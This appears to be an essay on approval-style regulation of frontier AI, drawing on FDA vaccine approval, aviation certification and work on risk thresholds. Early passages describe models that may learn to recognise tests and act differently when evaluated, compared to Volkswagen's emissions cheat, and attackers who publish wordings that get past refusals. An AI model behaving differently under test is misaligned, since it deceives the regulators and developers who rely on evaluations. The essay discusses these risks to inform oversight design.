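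Regulators have dealt before with a product that behaved differently when tested. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and ran the pollution controls fully only then. The legal limits on emissions stayed in place after the scandal, but European regulators now also measure cars' emissions on the road. Testers can similarly put AI models in settings copied from real use, and can examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers. Salvador (2024), in *Certified Safe*, a proposal for licensing frontier AI, suggests that the regulator repeat a sample of the developer's experiments without revealing which ones, and build up its own private collection of experiments.

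The Volkswagen case was easier in one way, because the company's engineers knew what the software was for and an employee eventually told the regulators. An AI developer may not know that its model has learned to recognise tests, and then its employees can't report it.

Viruses adapt too, and the FDA has coped by approving updated vaccines, but attackers can also read about a model's safeguards, share the methods that work and aim at the weakest point. An average is therefore a poor summary of a safeguard, though a fair one of a vaccine, since nobody chooses which vaccinated people meet the virus. A model that refuses 99.9% of dangerous requests gives little protection once someone publishes a wording that gets past it. A standard for safeguards should therefore specify how much effort a skilled attacker must need to get through, and a passing result should lapse when someone finds an easier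 way.

AI products also change after release. The FDA wanted proof that factories could make each batch of vaccine like the last, but AI developers update their models, and customers retrain them on their own data or connect them to new tools. Carpenter and Ezell note that such changes can alter a model's risks, which makes it hard to say when a modified model counts as a new product. The FDA faces a milder version of this problem when a vaccine is updated for a new strain, and it decides how much retesting each kind of change requires. An AI regulator could do the same for models that stay on the developer's computers.

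Open models are different, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards. Testers would have to assume that an attacker had already done so and judge the model without them.

### A century of practice

Vaccine trials already existed when the FDA needed them in 2020. Carpenter and Ezell study approval regulation, in which a regulator makes a company test its product and uses the results to decide what the company may do next. They set out the conditions that let this approach work for medicines and ask which hold for frontier AI.

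| Condition | Medicines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A clearly defined product | A molecule or device | A model that developers and users can keep altering |
| Known companies | Each drug has a sponsor that answers to the FDA | A few large developers, but many firms that build on their models |
| Tests that measure the risk | Known side effects and established statistics | No established indicators of catastrophic risk |
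| Visible testing | Regulators know which trials are under way | Developers disclose their testing unevenly |
| Visible development | Selling a drug in secret is difficult | Firms can use a model internally; very large training runs are easier to detect |

In 2024, Carpenter and Ezell worried most about two conditions, measurement and enforcement. Enforcement has become somewhat easier since then because of the new state and EU laws and the assessors inside two of the companies. Measurement has improved less. Testers can describe a model's abilities in more detail, but they still can't calculate how often such abilities lead to a catastrophe, because there are no past cases to count.

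Carpenter and Ezell say they are not claiming that approval regulation for AI is impossible. Their history of the FDA suggests that waiting for mature science could be a mistake. A 1902 law gave the government some control over which vaccines could be sold, but at first it could act against other medicines only after they went on sale. In 1937 a company sold a liquid antibiotic containing a chemical used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The next year Congress required evidence of safety before sale, and in 1962 it added a requirement for evidence of effectiveness. Methods for clinical trials developed alongside these powers, partly because companies that needed the regulator's permission had a reason to run better trials.

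That is a good argument for starting early. It is a less comforting model for AI, because deaths prompted some of the most important steps, and the worst AI accidents could be far larger. The FDA has also struggled to get companies to finish studies after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a review of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised.

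Salvador describes a step-by-step licensing process, based mainly on how the US aviation regulator certifies new types of aircraft. A developer would first need permission for any training run above a very large amount of computing power. During training, the regulator would list requirements for that model and its intended use, and the developer would plan an experiment for each one. After training, the developer would run the experiments and the regulator would check them. A model meant only for a company's own staff could face different requirements from one open to the public.

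This would have an outside regulator set each model's requirements before the decisive tests. The regulator would see how the half-trained model was performing while it wrote them. Salvador wants that information to shape the requirements, so that the regulator can respond to an unexpected ability. That flexibility would also let the developer argue for easier requirements once it knew where its model was weak, although it could no longer change them by itself.

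Writing a complete list of conditions is the hardest part. The rules for large passenger aircraft contain thousands of specific conditions, based on decades of accidents. Salvador calls the equivalent task for AI a deep challenge, since a list can leave out a danger nobody has thought of and two safeguards can fail together. Carpenter and Ezell recall that the stress tests banks ran before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

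*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) concludes that regulators should mostly start with principles rather than detailed lists, and move towards rules as good practice becomes clear. A principle states an aim, for example that developers reduce risks "to an acceptable level", while a rule prescribes something specific, such as a particular testing procedure. Rules are easier to enforce and plan around, but they go out of date quickly and encourage companies to tick boxes. The paper recommends giving regulators close access and wide discretion, and building up their expertise quickly. It would still make some requirements specific from the start, including what information developers must report.

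Their recommendation depends on several assumptions, chiefly that AI risks are poorly understood, that developers know more than regulators, that regulators are better at judging a company's safety measures than at writing them, and that rich companies can cope with uncertainty. They accept that heavier rules would be better if adequate safety measures already existed or if legal certainty were a main goal. American nuclear regulation did the opposite, starting with concrete rules and adding principles later.

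This argument is strongest against rules that dictate methods. A law requiring every developer to use today's preferred training technique could block a better one next year. The FDA's 50% efficacy threshold specified the result and left companies free to choose how to make the vaccine. A standard for results can also become outdated, because models soon get full marks on most AI tests, but a regulator can replace a test each year without telling anyone how to build a model.

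The unexplained suspension of Fable 5 showed the harm that discretion can do. Anthropic could absorb the loss, as Schuett and colleagues' assumption about rich companies would predict, but its rivals could learn little from the case. A principle guides companies only if the regulator publishes its decisions under that principle and the reasons for them, so that companies can better predict the next decision.

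### No agreed number

Even with better tests, someone would have to decide how much danger is too much. Koessler and colleagues want companies and regulators to write this down as a risk threshold, a limit on the probability and severity of harm. For example, they might prohibit a model from raising the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. Capability thresholds are easier to test against, but a company that sets one without estimating the risk may put it far too high or too low.

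Koessler and colleagues would therefore use a threshold for risk to help set the threshold for ability. Analysts would trace the steps from an ability to a disaster, estimate the probability of each step, and find the level of ability at which the total risk exceeds the limit. Suppose a regulator allows a model to add at most 0.01 percentage points to the yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people, and five groups attempt such an attack each year, each with a 0.001% chance of success without AI. The model may then add 0.002 percentage points to each group's chance, which would triple it. If there are 50 such groups, the model may add only 0.0002 points to each group's chance, which would raise it by a fifth.

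These invented figures show how a risk threshold could have set a pass mark for the novice trial. With five groups, the models pass if the upper bound is below 3, so the result of 2.62 is good enough. With 50 groups, the upper bound must be below 1.2, and the same result fails badly. Whether the models pass therefore depends on the number of attackers, which no laboratory trial can measure. Intelligence agencies may have some idea of that number, but developers know more about their models, so neither can do the whole calculation alone.

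A risk threshold also lets a regulator treat cyberattacks and biological weapons equally strictly, because it measures both in the same units. And it stops a company from deciding after the tests that a high risk is acceptable. But the company could get much the same result by lowering its estimate of the risk. Koessler and colleagues suggest having the regulator check the estimates, or asking separate experts about each step so that none of them controls the total. Even then, they would treat the estimates as one consideration among several.

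Work since then has produced more methods for setting risk limits than numerical limits. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) offered governments and companies principles and case studies for setting limits. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) still found no widely agreed criteria for when a risk becomes intolerable. It recommends Bayesian networks, which link the steps of an attack by conditional probabilities, so that analysts can update the overall risk estimate after a new test result or incident.

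*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 experts to compare this approach with one that estimates risk scenario by scenario. It reports no consensus on the best methods, although the EU's code of practice requires companies to use the "state of the art". Experts have to supply many of the probabilities in the networks, and it is hard to get well-calibrated figures from them.

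Companies have not filled the gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer 0% on whether it states the risk it would tolerate at least partly in numbers, because its framework referred only to "severe public safety risks". In other fields, the established practice is to set such criteria first. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) places the decision about how much risk is acceptable in the planning stage, before risk analysis, and finds that emerging AI practice often departs from established risk management.

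The lack of an agreed number may be less of an obstacle than it seems, because the FDA's 50% was also partly a convention, which officials chose without a formula. Regulators in other industries didn't wait for research to establish the right number either. Koessler and colleagues found that most of them seem to have copied their limits from one another, and that few had systematically compared costs with benefits. The limits on accidents that kill 1,000 people range from one in a million per year to one in 100 billion, a factor of 100,000. The American nuclear regulator published the first large-scale estimate of the probability of a catastrophic reactor failure only in 1975, when the country already had commercial reactors.

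But the FDA's 50% convention applied to something researchers could measure. Two analysts with the same test results for an AI model could give estimates of catastrophic risk that differ a hundredfold, and agreeing on a limit of 0.01% would not bring their estimates closer. So the FDA's example supports choosing a number by convention only where testers can measure what it limits, such as how much a model helps novices in a trial or how many hours an expert needs to defeat a safeguard.

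A convention of that kind could mislead people. Salvador warns that very specific requirements can miss important dangers while giving an illusion of safety. A developer might also train its model to do well on the chosen measure and little else. The regulator would need to keep checking the measure against better evidence and be willing to replace it, but it would not need to settle the probability of a catastrophe before setting a rule. Requiring the next novice trial to show an upper bound below 2 would be a policy judgement, much like the FDA's 50% threshold, and a regulator could announce it before the trial began.
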